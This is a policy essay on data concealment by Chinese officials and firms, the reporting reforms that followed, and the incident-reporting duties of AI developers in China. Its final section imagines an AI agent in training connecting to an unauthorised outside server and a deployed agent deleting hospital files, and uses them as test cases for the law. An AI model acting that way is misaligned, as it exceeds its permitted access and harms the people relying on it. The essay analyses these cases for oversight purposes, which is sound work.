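In 2004 the Chinese government began a programme to reduce accidental deaths that set each province safety targets known as "death ceilings", according to the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with Fisman. Officials who went over them hurt their chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang compared the ceilings with the deaths that provinces reported and found, in each category of accident, many more provinces just below the ceiling than just above it. Chance alone would not produce such a sharp break, and the two economists considered it suggestive of manipulation. But a province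 close to its limit in November could also stay under it by shutting its mines for the rest of the year, which would save lives. Reported deaths also fell further in provinces that tied city officials' promotion to safety. Because the figures came from the officials under pressure, that may mean safer workplaces, better hiding or both.

Researchers can examine air pollution more closely because cities report it daily. From 2001 to 2010 the central government judged cities partly by their number of "blue-sky days", on which the air pollution index was 100 or lower. This number fed into an annual environmental assessment, in which air quality counted for 20 of 100 points (Ghanem and Zhang 2013, *Effortless Perfection*). From 2006 a city earned all 20 if at least 85 per cent of its days were blue-sky days, about 310 a year, and none if fewer than 30 per cent were. Between those thresholds, each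 extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point.

Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily readings for 113 cities. Their main test relies on cities being unable to control their weather precisely, so days with readings just above the cut-off should be about as common as days just below it. In about half of the cities, the frequency of coarse-particle (PM10) readings instead changed sharply at the cut-off. There was no such change for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day qualified. Closing factories temporarily could push more days below the cut-off, but Ghanem and Zhang argue that it should not cause a sharp change there.

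Ghanem and Zhang then compared pairs of similar cities in the same province, using visibility as a rough guide to actual air quality. The suspicious readings tended to come on clear, windless days. Without wind to disperse it, a city had more pollution to explain away, and good visibility gave residents less reason to doubt a low figure. This matches the model's prediction, because the apparent cheating happened when p was low. They had no independent readings covering the whole period, and they describe their evidence as suggestive.

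*Turning a Blind Eye?* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2018) later estimated that cities manipulated about 3.1 per cent of their blue-sky days, or 8.5 days a year on average. Under the scoring formula, those days were worth a little under one point out of 20. The estimate covers only days that narrowly missed the cut-off, so it would not detect very bad days that a city hid.

Ghanem and colleagues also examined the careers of the cities' leaders and found that cities whose Party secretary had attended an elite university had about 2.4 more manipulated days a year. Among these secretaries, manipulation was associated with faster growth and better chances of promotion, while among the others it was associated with worse chances of promotion. The mayors' backgrounds made no difference, although mayors run the daily administration. The researchers reason that a mayor is unlikely to falsify data without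 at least the tacit consent of the Party secretary, who outranks him. These are correlations, and attending an elite university may be a proxy for ambition, connections or something else.

Two independent measures suggest that local governments under-reported air pollution. Greenstone, He and colleagues found that reported pollution rose when automatic monitors replaced readings that local officials could influence, although satellites showed no change in the actual air. Dirtier cities had under-reported more and richer ones less. *Local Monitoring Stations Under Report Air Pollution in China* describes significant differences in five large cities between readings from local government stations and those from monitors at US embassies and consulates. Some of that gap could come from the monitors' locations, so the satellite result is more convincing.

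Pan and Chen had rarer evidence of what officials knew and kept back. In late 2014 somebody leaked the emails of the Party's propaganda department in a prefecture (a city-level government) in south-central China. The department's job included collecting residents' online complaints and passing them to the province. It wrote some reports for the province and others only for use inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare the two.

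From January to November 2014 the department recorded 1,412 distinct complaints and sent 590 of them, or 42 per cent, to the province. Of the 78 that accused the prefecture's own government of wrongdoing, it sent 17, or 22 per cent. It sent complaints about county officials more often, but less so when prefecture leaders had ties to the county. It sent 38 per cent of those about counties where at least two prefecture leaders had been born or had worked, and 50 per cent of those about other counties. After Pan and Chen controlled for factors such as a complaint's tone, the number of people affected and whether the writer had first-hand knowledge, the department was still about 21 percentage points less likely to send complaints against the prefecture to the province.

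The department rarely needed to falsify anything. Its reports were true but incomplete, and Pan and Chen think officials are less likely to be punished for omissions than for inventing figures. Most complaints stayed online, on websites the prefecture could not censor, so the province could have found them if it had looked. By December 2016 the anti-corruption campaign had not affected any of the prefecture's top officials, and the Party secretary had risen to the province's leading Party body.

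This evidence covers one prefecture and one channel, and the province may have heard of some complaints by telephone or from the police. Pan and Chen could not prove that the emails were genuine, though the size and complexity of the archive make a forgery very unlikely. The prefecture does not seem to have been unusual, since leaders in 45 of 54 other randomly sampled prefectures had similar career incentives.

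Exposure can change how local officials behave. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent online requests for help to 2,103 county governments, and about a third replied. Some requests included a threat to complain to higher levels of government, and others a threat of collective protest. Either threat made counties considerably more likely to respond. The experiment tested replies to citizens, not disaster reporting, but these officials would have been weighing the chance that their superiors would hear.

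Most of this evidence is old. The blue-sky studies end in 2010 and the emails in 2014. A more recent conference paper, *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China*, links the introduction of automatic air monitors to firms manipulating their reported earnings. If the monitors caused the manipulation, pressure to meet pollution targets without faking the data led some managers to cheat on their earnings targets.

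### How much Beijing knows

The central government often finds out about bad news despite efforts to hold it back. Research by Qin, Strömberg and Wu, cited by Pan and Chen, found that posts on the social media site Weibo naming officials and mentioning corruption predicted later charges by the central authorities. Central leaders also make surprise visits and run apps through which citizens can report corruption directly. Paltemaa writes that in a grave emergency, the State Council often sends task groups that keep it informed of the real situation.

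Beijing sometimes knows about a weakness long before it causes a disaster. Yang describes how national legislators began inspecting disease control in eight provinces and regions in 2018. They reported weak local disease control centres, unstable funding and poor coordination between departments. The outbreak in Wuhan began the following year.

Detection does not always stop officials and firms from falsifying data. In October 2016 police in Xi'an arrested five environmental officials who had tampered with air monitors, including by stuffing them with cotton yarn. Two months later China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime. Yet inspectors who toured northern China in early 2017 found consultants who specialised in falsifying emissions data, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017).

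Some scholars therefore put less weight on local deceit than on what the central leadership wants. Yang notes that in February 2020 Xi Jinping admitted to confusion and abrupt reversals of policy in some places, but called for stronger capacity and better laws. In Yang's view, this drew attention away from incentives from the top, particularly the priority on stability maintenance. Paltemaa argues that official communication in a disaster is mainly meant to manage opinion, and only partly to help people cope. On this view, a city that withholds information is often doing what its superiors want.

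The central government decided not to count some air pollution, so cities did not have to falsify data about it. Ghanem and Zhang recount that in 2000, as growing car use made cities miss the air standards, the national regulator dropped nitrogen oxides from its list of pollutants and relaxed the limits for nitrogen dioxide and ozone. The standards did not include fine particles (PM2.5), which seriously harm health, until 2012.

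Superiors may also prefer not to know what their subordinates are hiding. Pan and Chen describe how a senior official who cannot monitor his subordinates closely can leave the reporting channels as they are, even if he suspects concealment, and plead ignorance if a scandal breaks. This can work at any level, and it resembles the way the National Health Commission and Wuhan officials each pointed to the other's responsibilities in January 2020.

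But central preferences do not explain all concealment. Zhengzhou officials hid deaths from the central government even though it repeatedly asked for the death toll, and the leaked emails show a prefecture hiding complaints from its province. Local motives better explain why superiors are not informed, and central preferences better explain why the public is not told. Wuhan had both problems, the first in December and the second after the teleconference of 14 January.

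The two explanations are also connected in the model, because the central government largely sets R and S. A leadership that prizes calm makes speaking up riskier, and one that punishes officials only after a visible disaster leaves most early silence unpunished. The leadership can also change its approach, as it did on air quality. Beijing tolerated doubtful figures for about a decade, then announced in 2012 that automatic monitors would send readings straight to the central government and the public.

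## What has brought hidden information out, and what reforms changed

Beijing had air monitors send their readings straight to the capital, so it no longer needed local officials to pass on bad news. Information that officials or firms wanted to hide has also come out in China through central investigators, leaks, outside laboratories, cases abroad and people willing to report. These channels differ mainly in how early they work, and most reforms since 2015 try to strengthen the earlier ones.

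### Central investigators

Central government investigators have the strongest powers to uncover hidden facts, and pressure from above did the most to correct the Zhengzhou death toll. But investigators arrive after the harm, and only if a senior official decides to send them. That decision can be quick after a big industrial accident. A fireworks plant in Liuyang, Hunan province, exploded on the afternoon of 4 May 2026, and the central government announced its investigation team the next day, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council to set up team to probe fireworks plant explosion* (2026).

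Beijing leaves the investigation of many natural disasters to provincial governments. In August 2025 flash floods in Yuzhong county, Gansu, left 32 people dead and 19 missing. Gansu's government investigated and published its report in April 2026. Global Times' *NW China's Gansu releases investigation and assessment report on mountain torrent disaster* (2026) covers the rain, the terrain and the rehousing of survivors, but not the warnings, the evacuation or the conduct of any official.

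The central report on another 2025 flood, which killed 32 people at a care home in Beijing's Miyun district, went further. According to Xinhua's summary, *Report on fatal flood disaster at Beijing elderly care center released* (2026), the investigators blamed a record flood but also found inadequate monitoring and early warning, poor patrols of the river embankments and an ineffective early response. The authorities disciplined 17 officials or otherwise held them to account. Investigators had also found poor warnings and a slow response in Zhengzhou four years earlier.

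Beijing has started to check some local investigations before they close. Under a 2026 State Council document on fire safety, local authorities must send the national fire service their draft reports on fires of the "larger" grade before approving them. There were 58 such fires in 2025. A fire official said the aim was to stop local authorities from playing down serious accidents.

### Leaks and social media

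Leaks bring out hidden information fastest because nobody has to approve them. The leaks in Wuhan worked because they reached the head of the national disease control centre, who had the authority to send a team.

A leak of this kind needs a document or a witness, and a reader who believes it. The person who sends it takes all the risk for the benefit of strangers. Li Wenliang supplied evidence, but the police used his mistake about the virus against him. In Tianjin, none of the offices that had Ruihai's chemicals on file is known to have warned the public, and their officials seem to have seen nothing unusual in the records.

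### Outside laboratories and foreign cases

Scientists whose careers did not depend on the Wuhan government helped correct the official account in January 2020. Yang gives much of the credit to a network outside Wuhan and Beijing, which included scientists who had studied the virus in Shanghai and Shenzhen and epidemiologists from Hong Kong and Taiwan. The epidemiologists visited Wuhan in mid-January and asked officials pointed questions about particular patients. Thailand and Japan then found infected travellers, and Chinese officials could not leave those cases out of the count.

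Laboratories are a limited source because Chinese officials can control their samples and what they publish, as the National Health Commission did with its order of 3 January. Officials cannot control evidence from foreign cases in the same way, but those cases appear only after the danger has crossed a border.

An outside laboratory is also not independent if it works for the people it is checking. In June 2026 the State Council's work-safety committee published a notice on falsified safety records. One case was a motorway bridge in Shaanxi province that collapsed in July 2024, leaving 62 people dead or missing. A manager at the testing firm had found that the bridge's piles did not match the design length, and he changed the recorded lengths and the original ultrasound traces. The firm found out, but it corrected nothing and issued the test report.

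### Automatic sensors

Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu measured the effect of switching to automatic air monitors. Cities switched on different dates, and the economists made 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after a switch. Recorded coarse-particle pollution rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher, with no matching change in the satellite data. If the new readings were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution (35 parts in every 135). Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch, which suggests that residents would have protected themselves more if they had known the true figures.

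This is the best evidence that removing records from local control makes them more accurate. But air pollution is an easy case, because scientists knew what to measure, the same machine worked everywhere, and nobody had to decide whether a reading was worth reporting. In Wuhan in December 2019, no meter could have recognised an unfamiliar pneumonia.

Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that Party leaders want to use cameras to see events on the street directly, without relying on officials who have their own agendas. He reports that China has 700 million cameras, one for every two citizens. Beijing shares an AI surveillance system with neighbouring Hebei, but news from Tibet still passes through layers of officials.

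Weber also gives an example of how little this can help. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng at night. The authorities had weeks of footage, but the scale still shocked them. He adds that if Beijing can see everything, citizens will hold it responsible for local failures. Central leaders could then no longer use the plea of ignorance that Pan and Chen described.

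Firms can also hide people and places from sensors. On 22 May 2026 an explosion at a coal mine in Qinyuan, Shanxi province, killed 82 people. Chinese media reported that the mine had kept a false set of drawings, that the headcount it displayed differed greatly from the number of miners underground, and that some miners were not carrying their location tags. Within a week Vice-premier Zhang Guoqing called for severe punishment of mines that hide coal faces or fake their safety monitoring.

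### People who report

Workers, doctors and neighbours can report a danger before any investigator or sensor notices it, but many of the tips that reach officials come after a death. On 4 March 2026 a machine killed a worker on a building site in the Longgang district of Shenzhen. The firms took the victim to hospital themselves, paid compensation and reported nothing, according to the district government's investigation report, *龙岗南湾深圳国际综合物流枢纽中心项目（C2）一标段“3·4”一般机械伤害死亡事故调查报告*. A tip exposed them, and officials had confirmed the tip by 14 April.

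Another death stayed hidden for nearly five years. In July 2021 a man repairing a sprinkler pipe at a factory site in Tumxuk, Xinjiang, fell from a scaffold about 2.5 metres high and died 12 days later. No safety department heard of the accident until 23 March 2026, when the Ministry of Emergency Management passed down a lead, according to a report by the city's government (第三师图木舒克市).

To get earlier warnings, the state has to make reporting safer or more profitable than staying silent. In July 2026 the Ministry of Emergency Management publicised cases from several industries in which people were rewarded for promptly reporting hazards inside their firms. Legislators have gone furthest in public health, where they have promised immunity as well as rewards to some people who report.

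### Why bird flu went better in 2013

On 31 March 2013 China told the World Health Organization (WHO) that three people in Shanghai and the eastern province of Anhui had caught H7N9, a bird flu virus never before seen in humans. The national disease control centre had confirmed the infections two days earlier, and it shared the genetic sequences with foreign scientists on the day of the announcement. Shanghai closed its live poultry markets within a week. In January 2020 the national centre held back the coronavirus genome for more than a week.

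The 2013 announcement was not especially quick, coming nearly six weeks after the first of the three patients fell ill on 19 February. The improvement was that nobody held the news back once the national laboratory had its result.

Several differences probably explain this. Laboratories across China already tested for flu, so a sample that was clearly flu but matched no known human strain stood out, and there was a set procedure for sending it to the national centre. Patients in two provinces fell ill with the same virus, so no single city could treat it as a local matter. Most patients had caught the virus from poultry, so officials could announce the danger together with a remedy, closing the poultry markets, that cost far less than closing a city. H7N9 shows that the Chinese system can publish bad news promptly, though in this case the conditions made it easier to do so.

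### Chemical safety after Tianjin

In December 2016 the State Council's general office began a three-year campaign that included mapping chemical hazards and building the shared database the Tianjin investigators had called for. In 2017 it ordered firms making dangerous chemicals in built-up areas to upgrade, move or close.

The database still relied on what firms declared. On 21 March 2019, less than four years after the Tianjin explosion, a chemical plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, exploded and killed 78 people. State Council investigators found that the owner, Tianjiayi, had illegally stored nitrated waste for years and deliberately concealed it from the authorities. As in Tianjin, the firm had left its most dangerous material off the record.

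Officials then relied more on sensors and criminal law. The Ministry of Emergency Management linked instruments at major hazard sources to an online warning system. The system covers only sites the authorities know about, so it would have missed Ruihai's unregistered yard. Since March 2021 it has also been a crime to tamper with, hide or destroy safety monitoring data if this creates a real danger of a deadly accident. The maximum sentence is a year in prison.

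In the model of the decision to report, staying silent about faint signs carried little risk because punishment depended on an accident. The crime does not require an accident, so it removes that condition, at least for data from safety equipment. But prosecutors can bring the charge before an accident only if somebody checks the equipment, and the reports from Qinyuan suggest that inspectors there did not check well enough.

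### The health laws of 2025

The 2024 Emergency Response Law bans misreporting in emergencies in general. Two further laws cover disease. The revised Infectious Disease Law took effect on 1 September 2025, and the new Public Health Emergency Response Law took effect in November 2025.

The National Health Commission published a draft of the first law in October 2020 that already covered unexplained diseases and protected people who reported them lawfully. Legislators took another four and a half years to pass the final version. In Yang's reading, officials could not settle the text while their COVID policy was still changing, and the leadership did not welcome a close look at Wuhan because it had staked its legitimacy on that policy's success.

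The revised law targets the kinds of delay seen in December 2019. Officials may treat a sudden outbreak of unknown cause as a Class A disease, the category that allows the strictest measures, without waiting to identify the germ. County and city governments may issue warnings and start an emergency response to such an outbreak themselves. Hospitals, blood banks and local disease control centres must enter suspected outbreaks and clusters of unexplained illness in the direct reporting system within two hours, according to *How China's Preparing for the Next Pandemic*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy. Officials and institutions that delay or interfere with a report face penalties.

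The protections for people who report are narrower than the phrase "whistleblower protection" suggests.

| Rule | Who benefits | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious Disease Law, Article 51 | Those who report in good faith | No punishment if the alert proves wrong; possible reward |
| Public Health Emergency Response Law | Those who report a suspected health emergency | Reporting immunity |
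| Trial measures of February 2026 | Institutions and staff who are first to report a major outbreak | Official commendation and reward |

All three rules concern reports to the authorities. A doctor who enters an unexplained pneumonia in the network and turns out to be wrong now has a much better defence. But none of the rules clearly covers a doctor who warns friends in a private chat, as Li Wenliang did, or a scientist who publishes a genome without permission, as Zhang Yongzhen did.

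According to the ChinaTalk analysis, this is probably not enough. It gives early reporting a C-minus, among the lowest grades in the review. The law does not define good faith or make clear what a report should include, so a doctor who remembers Wuhan might still hesitate. The analysis also notes that the law's new fines, up to 1,000 yuan for an individual and 20,000 for an organisation, apply to those who disobey disease-control orders. Much heavier penalties for officials who conceal early signals would have addressed the failures in Wuhan more directly.

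Immunity also removes only part of the penalty for speaking up. It can stop the police or a disciplinary office from punishing a doctor, but it can't easily stop a hospital director from passing her over for promotion a year later. If, in the model's invented numbers, immunity cuts the penalty for reporting a faint sign from 1 to 0.6, she is still better off keeping quiet, because the expected penalty for silence is 0.35.

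A reward could close the gap, but much depends on when the state pays it. Under a November 2025 notice, local authorities should offer incentives for reports they have verified. If a faint sign has a 5 per cent chance of proving real, a reward paid only in that case is worth a twentieth of its face value when the doctor decides whether to report. To make up the missing 0.25, the reward would have to exceed 5, or half the full penalty for concealment. A small payment for every careful report, right or wrong, would do more to close the gap than a large prize for the first person to find the next pandemic.

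### More places to report

Officials have also added channels for warnings. Under the November 2025 notice, provinces are to take tips on infectious disease from the public through hotlines, websites and WeChat. Disease surveillance rules issued a month later require monitoring of fever clinic visits, online drug sales and internet discussion, as well as confirmed cases. Yang sees this as an attempt to make it harder for anyone to block an unusual signal. For example, monitoring may detect a surge in fever medicine sales even if a hospital doesn't report its cases.

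Hospitals must promptly report abnormal signals to local disease control centres. This is the weak point, because before COVID-19 those centres answered in practice to local governments. A national disease control administration, set up in 2021, now leads the local centres in professional matters and has supervisory powers that the old national centre lacked. But it started with 170 administrative posts. Hubei did not open its provincial branch until May 2023, and officials did not report the network complete at every level until September 2024. The branches strengthen the ministries' vertical line of command, but local leaders keep their own authority.

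### Has behaviour changed?

Official statistics don't show whether concealment has declined. Xinhua's *China reports decline in workplace fatalities, enhanced disaster resilience in 2025* (2026) gives the Ministry of Emergency Management's count of 19,884 work accidents in 2025, down 8.7 per cent, and 18,261 deaths, down 7 per cent. It gives no figure for accidents that firms concealed and officials later discovered, so the fall is as hard to interpret as the provincial figures under the "death ceilings". The article also reports no accidents graded "especially serious" in 2025. The 32 deaths at the Miyun care home would have been enough for that grade, but investigators classed the flood as a natural disaster.

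At a press conference on 27 February 2026, Li Haowen, who runs the ministry's investigation and statistics department, said that central teams routinely publish their reports on major accidents in full but that local authorities often withhold theirs. Caixin's *China Pushes Local Officials to Stop Hiding Accident Reports* (2026) gives the example of a fatal school fire in Henan in 2024, whose report came out nearly two years late. The ministry promised direct supervision, random checks and a link between openness and officials' performance reviews. According to a translated summary, GMT8 Press' *Emergency Management Department* (2026), it also forbade local authorities to publish a report and then withdraw it a few days later, which suggests that some had done so.

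This campaign aims to tell the public what investigations have found. It does not directly help officials discover an accident that a firm has hidden, as in Shenzhen or Tumxuk. But families and journalists can check published reports, and an official who expects publication has a little more to fear from a false one. Li set an example at the same event by explaining a steel plant explosion in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, that had killed ten people in January. Jiang (2026), in *Supervisors blamed for blast at a steel plant that killed 10*, reported that a steam tank had leaked heavily for about an hour and a half before it blew up, and that the plant had not stopped production. Nothing was hidden during the leak, so better reporting rules would not have helped unless someone had been willing to halt the plant.

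People have continued to falsify records since the reforms. In August 2025 a railway bridge under construction over the Yellow River in Qinghai province collapsed, leaving 16 people dead or missing. Investigators found that 18 of the 21 subcontracts they examined involved illegal subcontracting, and that the project's managers had prepared a second set of contracts that followed the rules to show inspectors. The State Council's work-safety committee listed this case in the same notice as the Shaanxi bridge, where hidden information also came out only after people had died.

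Some evidence points the other way. On 16 October 2026 the State Council's emergency ministry said that inspectors had found considerably more major hazards per thousand checks in the second and third quarters than a year earlier. It credited a drive against lax enforcement that it began after the year's serious accidents. Either stricter inspections or more dangerous workplaces could explain the increase, and the ministry has an interest in the first explanation.

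The hardest test of public health reporting since Wuhan came before the new laws, when China abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022. Health officials counted as COVID deaths only people who had died of respiratory failure caused by the virus. They announced a few dozen deaths in the first month, while hospitals were overflowing. On 14 January 2023, after public criticism from the WHO, they announced 59,938 deaths in hospitals since 8 December. As in January 2020, a narrow definition had produced a low count without anyone needing to invent a number. This time the same officials corrected the count within weeks.

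In November 2023 the WHO asked China for details of pneumonia among children in the north. The WHO's notice at the time recorded that Chinese health officials held a call and supplied the data the day after the request. The ChinaTalk analysis presents China's answer as significantly delayed, which may make the episode seem more damning than it is.

A rising death toll does not by itself show concealment. On 26 July 2026 a flash flood hit a camping area in Weiyuan county, Gansu. Guangming Online's *Rescue and relief work underway following flash flood in China's Gansu* (2026) reported ten dead as of 6 p.m., while rescuers were still at work. Fatimah (2026) reported in *China* that state media put the toll at 25 a week after the flood. Rescuers who keep finding bodies would produce such a rise, and it does not resemble Zhengzhou's four days without a report. The national disaster commission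 told Gansu to investigate and said it would oversee the work, according to Xinhua's *China to oversee probe into deadly flash flood in Gansu* (2026). Gansu appears to have published no findings by mid-October 2026, so it is too early to say whether its officials reported honestly.

### Yang's "qualified yes"

Yang gives "a qualified yes" to the question of whether China would respond better to the next new disease. His reasons are mostly institutional. Warnings can now go through more channels, so a single hospital or city is less likely to block them. Officials can act before they know the cause of an outbreak, and the law specifies who must report and how a response escalates. He expects the largest gains in the middle and later phases of an outbreak.

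He is least confident about the first days, when the evidence is unclear and an alarm may embarrass someone. He argues that the reforms made the Party-state stronger but did not give health experts any independence from it. The new administration must uphold the Party's leadership. The laws forbid concealment, but reporting bad news is still risky for local officials, who have careers to protect and calm to maintain.

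The post-SARS network supports his caution, since it also looked strong on paper before it failed in Wuhan. As a rough measure of progress since then, the ChinaTalk analysis estimates that a local official or doctor could have acted on 20 to 30 per cent of the old provisions as written, and on closer to 40 per cent of the new ones.

One change addresses the political problem directly, at least on paper. Doctors who raise a false alarm through the official channel now have explicit legal protection, which they lacked in 2019. Whether they trust that protection will depend on what happens to the first few who turn out to be wrong. Yang wrote in April 2026, seven months after the revised law took effect and before any new disease had tested it.

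## What AI firms and officials in China must report, and what they have disclosed

Chinese hospitals must now report a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases within two hours. AI developers in China have no equally clear duty to report a sign of danger that nobody yet understands. They must report many other problems, such as data leaks, network failures, software flaws and banned content. Some of these duties could be read broadly enough to cover an early AI warning sign, but the most detailed ones apply only after harm has occurred.

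### Three warning signs

Suppose a firm in Hangzhou tests a new AI model before release and finds that it gives people with no training in biology real help towards making a weapon from a germ.

During training, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) connects to an outside server that nobody told it to use. The firm's firewall cuts the connection.

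After the agent's release, a hospital uses it to tidy patient records. The agent misreads an instruction and starts deleting files. A technician stops it and restores the files from a backup.

None of these events has hurt anyone. The answers in the table are interpretations of rules that officials mostly wrote for other purposes, so a regulator might disagree.

| Warning sign | Is there a binding duty to report? | To whom, and how fast |
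|---|---|---|
| A test before release shows help with weapons | None that clearly applies | No deadline |
| An agent in training acts without authorisation | Not if the action does no serious harm | If it does, the provincial internet regulator within four hours |
| A near miss in deployment | Probably, if a defect in the product caused it | The responsible regulator "promptly", or within 24 hours if it threatens national security or the public interest |

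### Incidents that have done harm

In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, effective 1 November. They apply to every "network operator", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so they cover AI developers. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an unofficial English translation, defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and adversely affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be human action, an attack, a software defect or a natural disaster. Damage by an AI agent would therefore presumably count, but a dangerous test result would not, because it has not caused any damage.

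The measures sort incidents into four grades, and lawyers disagree about which grades firms must report. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) says the duty starts at the third-highest grade, "relatively large", while Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* says it covers all four. The translated text supports Morgan Lewis, since it limits the duty to the top three grades.

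An incident has to meet only one threshold to fall into a grade. These are the main ones that Latham & Watkins list:

| Measure | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal data leaked | over 1 million | over 10 million | over 100 million |
| Direct loss (yuan) | over 5 million | over 20 million | over 100 million |
| Critical infrastructure completely down | over 10 minutes | over 1 hour | over 6 hours |
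| People cut off from services such as water or power | over 100,000 | over 1 million | over 10 million |

An incident can also reach these grades without meeting any numerical threshold if it poses a serious enough threat to national security, social order or the public interest. This gives regulators some discretion, but only over events that already count as incidents.

None of the numerical thresholds refers to deaths or injuries. If a network incident sets off a wider emergency or an accident at work, the Cybersecurity Law requires officials to follow the Emergency Response Law and the work-safety rules. If an AI system caused a factory explosion, Order 493 would therefore apply, with its one-hour deadline and its requirement to report through the county.

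Incidents confined to networks follow a shorter reporting route, with three deadlines that the Cyberspace Administration set out in published answers to reporters. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power or telecommunications networks, have one hour to tell the police and the department that protects their sector. Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own internet security office. Everyone else, which would include most AI developers, has four hours to tell the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration. That branch then has one hour to report incidents of the two highest grades to Beijing.

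News of a major incident at the Hangzhou firm should therefore reach the national regulator within five hours, without relying on county or city officials to pass it on. That removes two of the levels where information got stuck in Wuhan and Zhengzhou. But reports still go through the province, which may have promoted the firm as a local success. The published answers also give no deadline for the province to forward a "relatively major" incident, the lowest reportable grade.

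Latham & Watkins thinks the four hours probably start when the operator becomes aware of the incident, although the measures do not specify this. A firm that can't yet explain what happened may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. The report should cover the systems involved, the harm, the likely cause, possible attackers and the steps the firm has taken. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the firm must send a full analysis, including who was responsible and what it learned.

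The measures use the same four reporting offences as the accident rules. An operator that commits one of them faces a heavier penalty if serious harm results. One that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none. This leniency makes reporting less risky for operators, but it covers only incidents that have already happened, and the regulator decides whether to grant it. The reporting immunity in the 2025 health laws is stronger, because it protects people whose warnings turn out to be wrong.

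The Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended in October 2025 with effect from January 2026, sets the fines. According to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an operator that neglects its duties on incidents, including reporting, faces a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The fine rises with the consequences, to between 2 million and 10 million yuan if they are "exceptionally severe", in which case the managers responsible also pay up to 1 million yuan each. Ten million yuan is about $1.5 million, which is very little for a large technology company. The law also lets regulators enter violations in public credit records.

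If the firewall worked, the measures do not require a report about the agent that contacted an outside server. If the agent had broken into another company's network, the need for a report would depend on the damage. A break-in that cost the victim 4 million yuan and exposed half a million people's data would fall below both of those thresholds, though the victim, as the network's operator, would still have to tell the police about a suspected crime. It is unclear whether the AI developer would have its own duty to report, since the harm would be to another operator's network.

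### Risks that have done no harm yet

Two other rules apply before harm occurs. Under Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, firms that find "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in their network products or services must fix the problem at once, tell users promptly and report to the authorities. According to Latham & Watkins, the data security regulations that took effect in January 2025 are stricter, giving firms 24 hours to report such a risk if it threatens national security or the public interest.

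The hospital's near miss fits these rules fairly well, because the firm is already providing the agent as a service and a tendency to delete the wrong files is a defect. But the firm has to learn of the defect first. The incident measures require operators to sign contracts under which their security and maintenance contractors tell them about incidents, but have no matching requirement for customers to tell developers. A hospital that recovered its files might simply stop using the agent without telling the firm.

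The test showing help with weapons is much harder to fit into these rules. The firm has not released the model, so it may not yet be providing any product or service. Even after release, its lawyers could argue that the model has no legal security defect. The law defines cybersecurity as keeping networks stable and data intact, secret and available, and a chatbot that explains how to grow a dangerous germ may be working perfectly. But "other risks" is broad, and few things threaten the public interest more than a biological weapon. The firm would have a respectable argument for staying quiet, though a regulator that wanted the report could probably insist on it.

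The penalty for not reporting a known defect is also small at first. The firm receives a warning and an order to correct the failure, and is fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan only if it refuses or if harm results.

Chinese law is stricter about banned content. Under Article 49, an operator that finds users publishing prohibited information must stop it from spreading, keep records and report it. Regulators may fine a firm up to 500,000 yuan for not reporting, without waiting for harm or a refusal to comply. The 2023 rules on generative AI similarly require providers of public chatbots to act and report to the authorities when they find illegal output or a user breaking the law with the service. So if the Hangzhou firm caught a customer using the released model to plan an attack, it would have to report that customer, but it would not clearly have to report its own earlier test showing that such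 an attack was possible.

The law also lets regulators immediately fine people who publish security flaws in breach of the rules. The fines are 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 1 million in serious cases, so an engineer worried about a dangerous flaw has reason to check the rules before going public. Article 15 gives anyone the right to report acts that endanger cybersecurity and requires officials to keep the person's identity secret. It includes no explicit protection for someone who reports in good faith but is mistaken.

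Officials can demand information before a firm reports anything. When the risk of incidents rises, provincial and central authorities may order institutions and individuals to collect and report information. If they find a significant risk in a network, they may summon the head of the firm. Operators of critical infrastructure must also test their networks at least once a year and send in the results, which is the nearest thing in the law to compulsory disclosure of safety tests. These powers are enough for regulators to demand a developer's test results if they know or suspect that there is something to ask for.

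### Plans and standards that mention AI

Several official texts refer directly to AI dangers, but they bind firms less than the general network rules do. Under the new Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, the state supports AI research and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, treats the article as a statement of principle that creates no direct legal duty for many firms.

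The national emergency plan's listing of AI security in February 2025 matters mostly as a political signal. Two months later, Xi Jinping called at a Politburo study session for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks, which they define as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. They seem right about official concern, but the plan lists AI under "mass monitoring and prevention". That approach suits landslides because thousands of villagers can watch the same slope, whereas only a handful of employees would see an AI agent misbehave in training.

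The most specific guidance comes from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Its emergency guidelines for generative AI services, issued in September 2025 after a draft the previous December, sort incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and hidden backdoors, and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases of Chinese emergency management: prevention, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. They recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and they tell providers to look for emergencies as early as possible. A firm that followed them would be more likely to notice the hospital's near miss. However, the guidelines are not legally binding, and they concern services that are already running.

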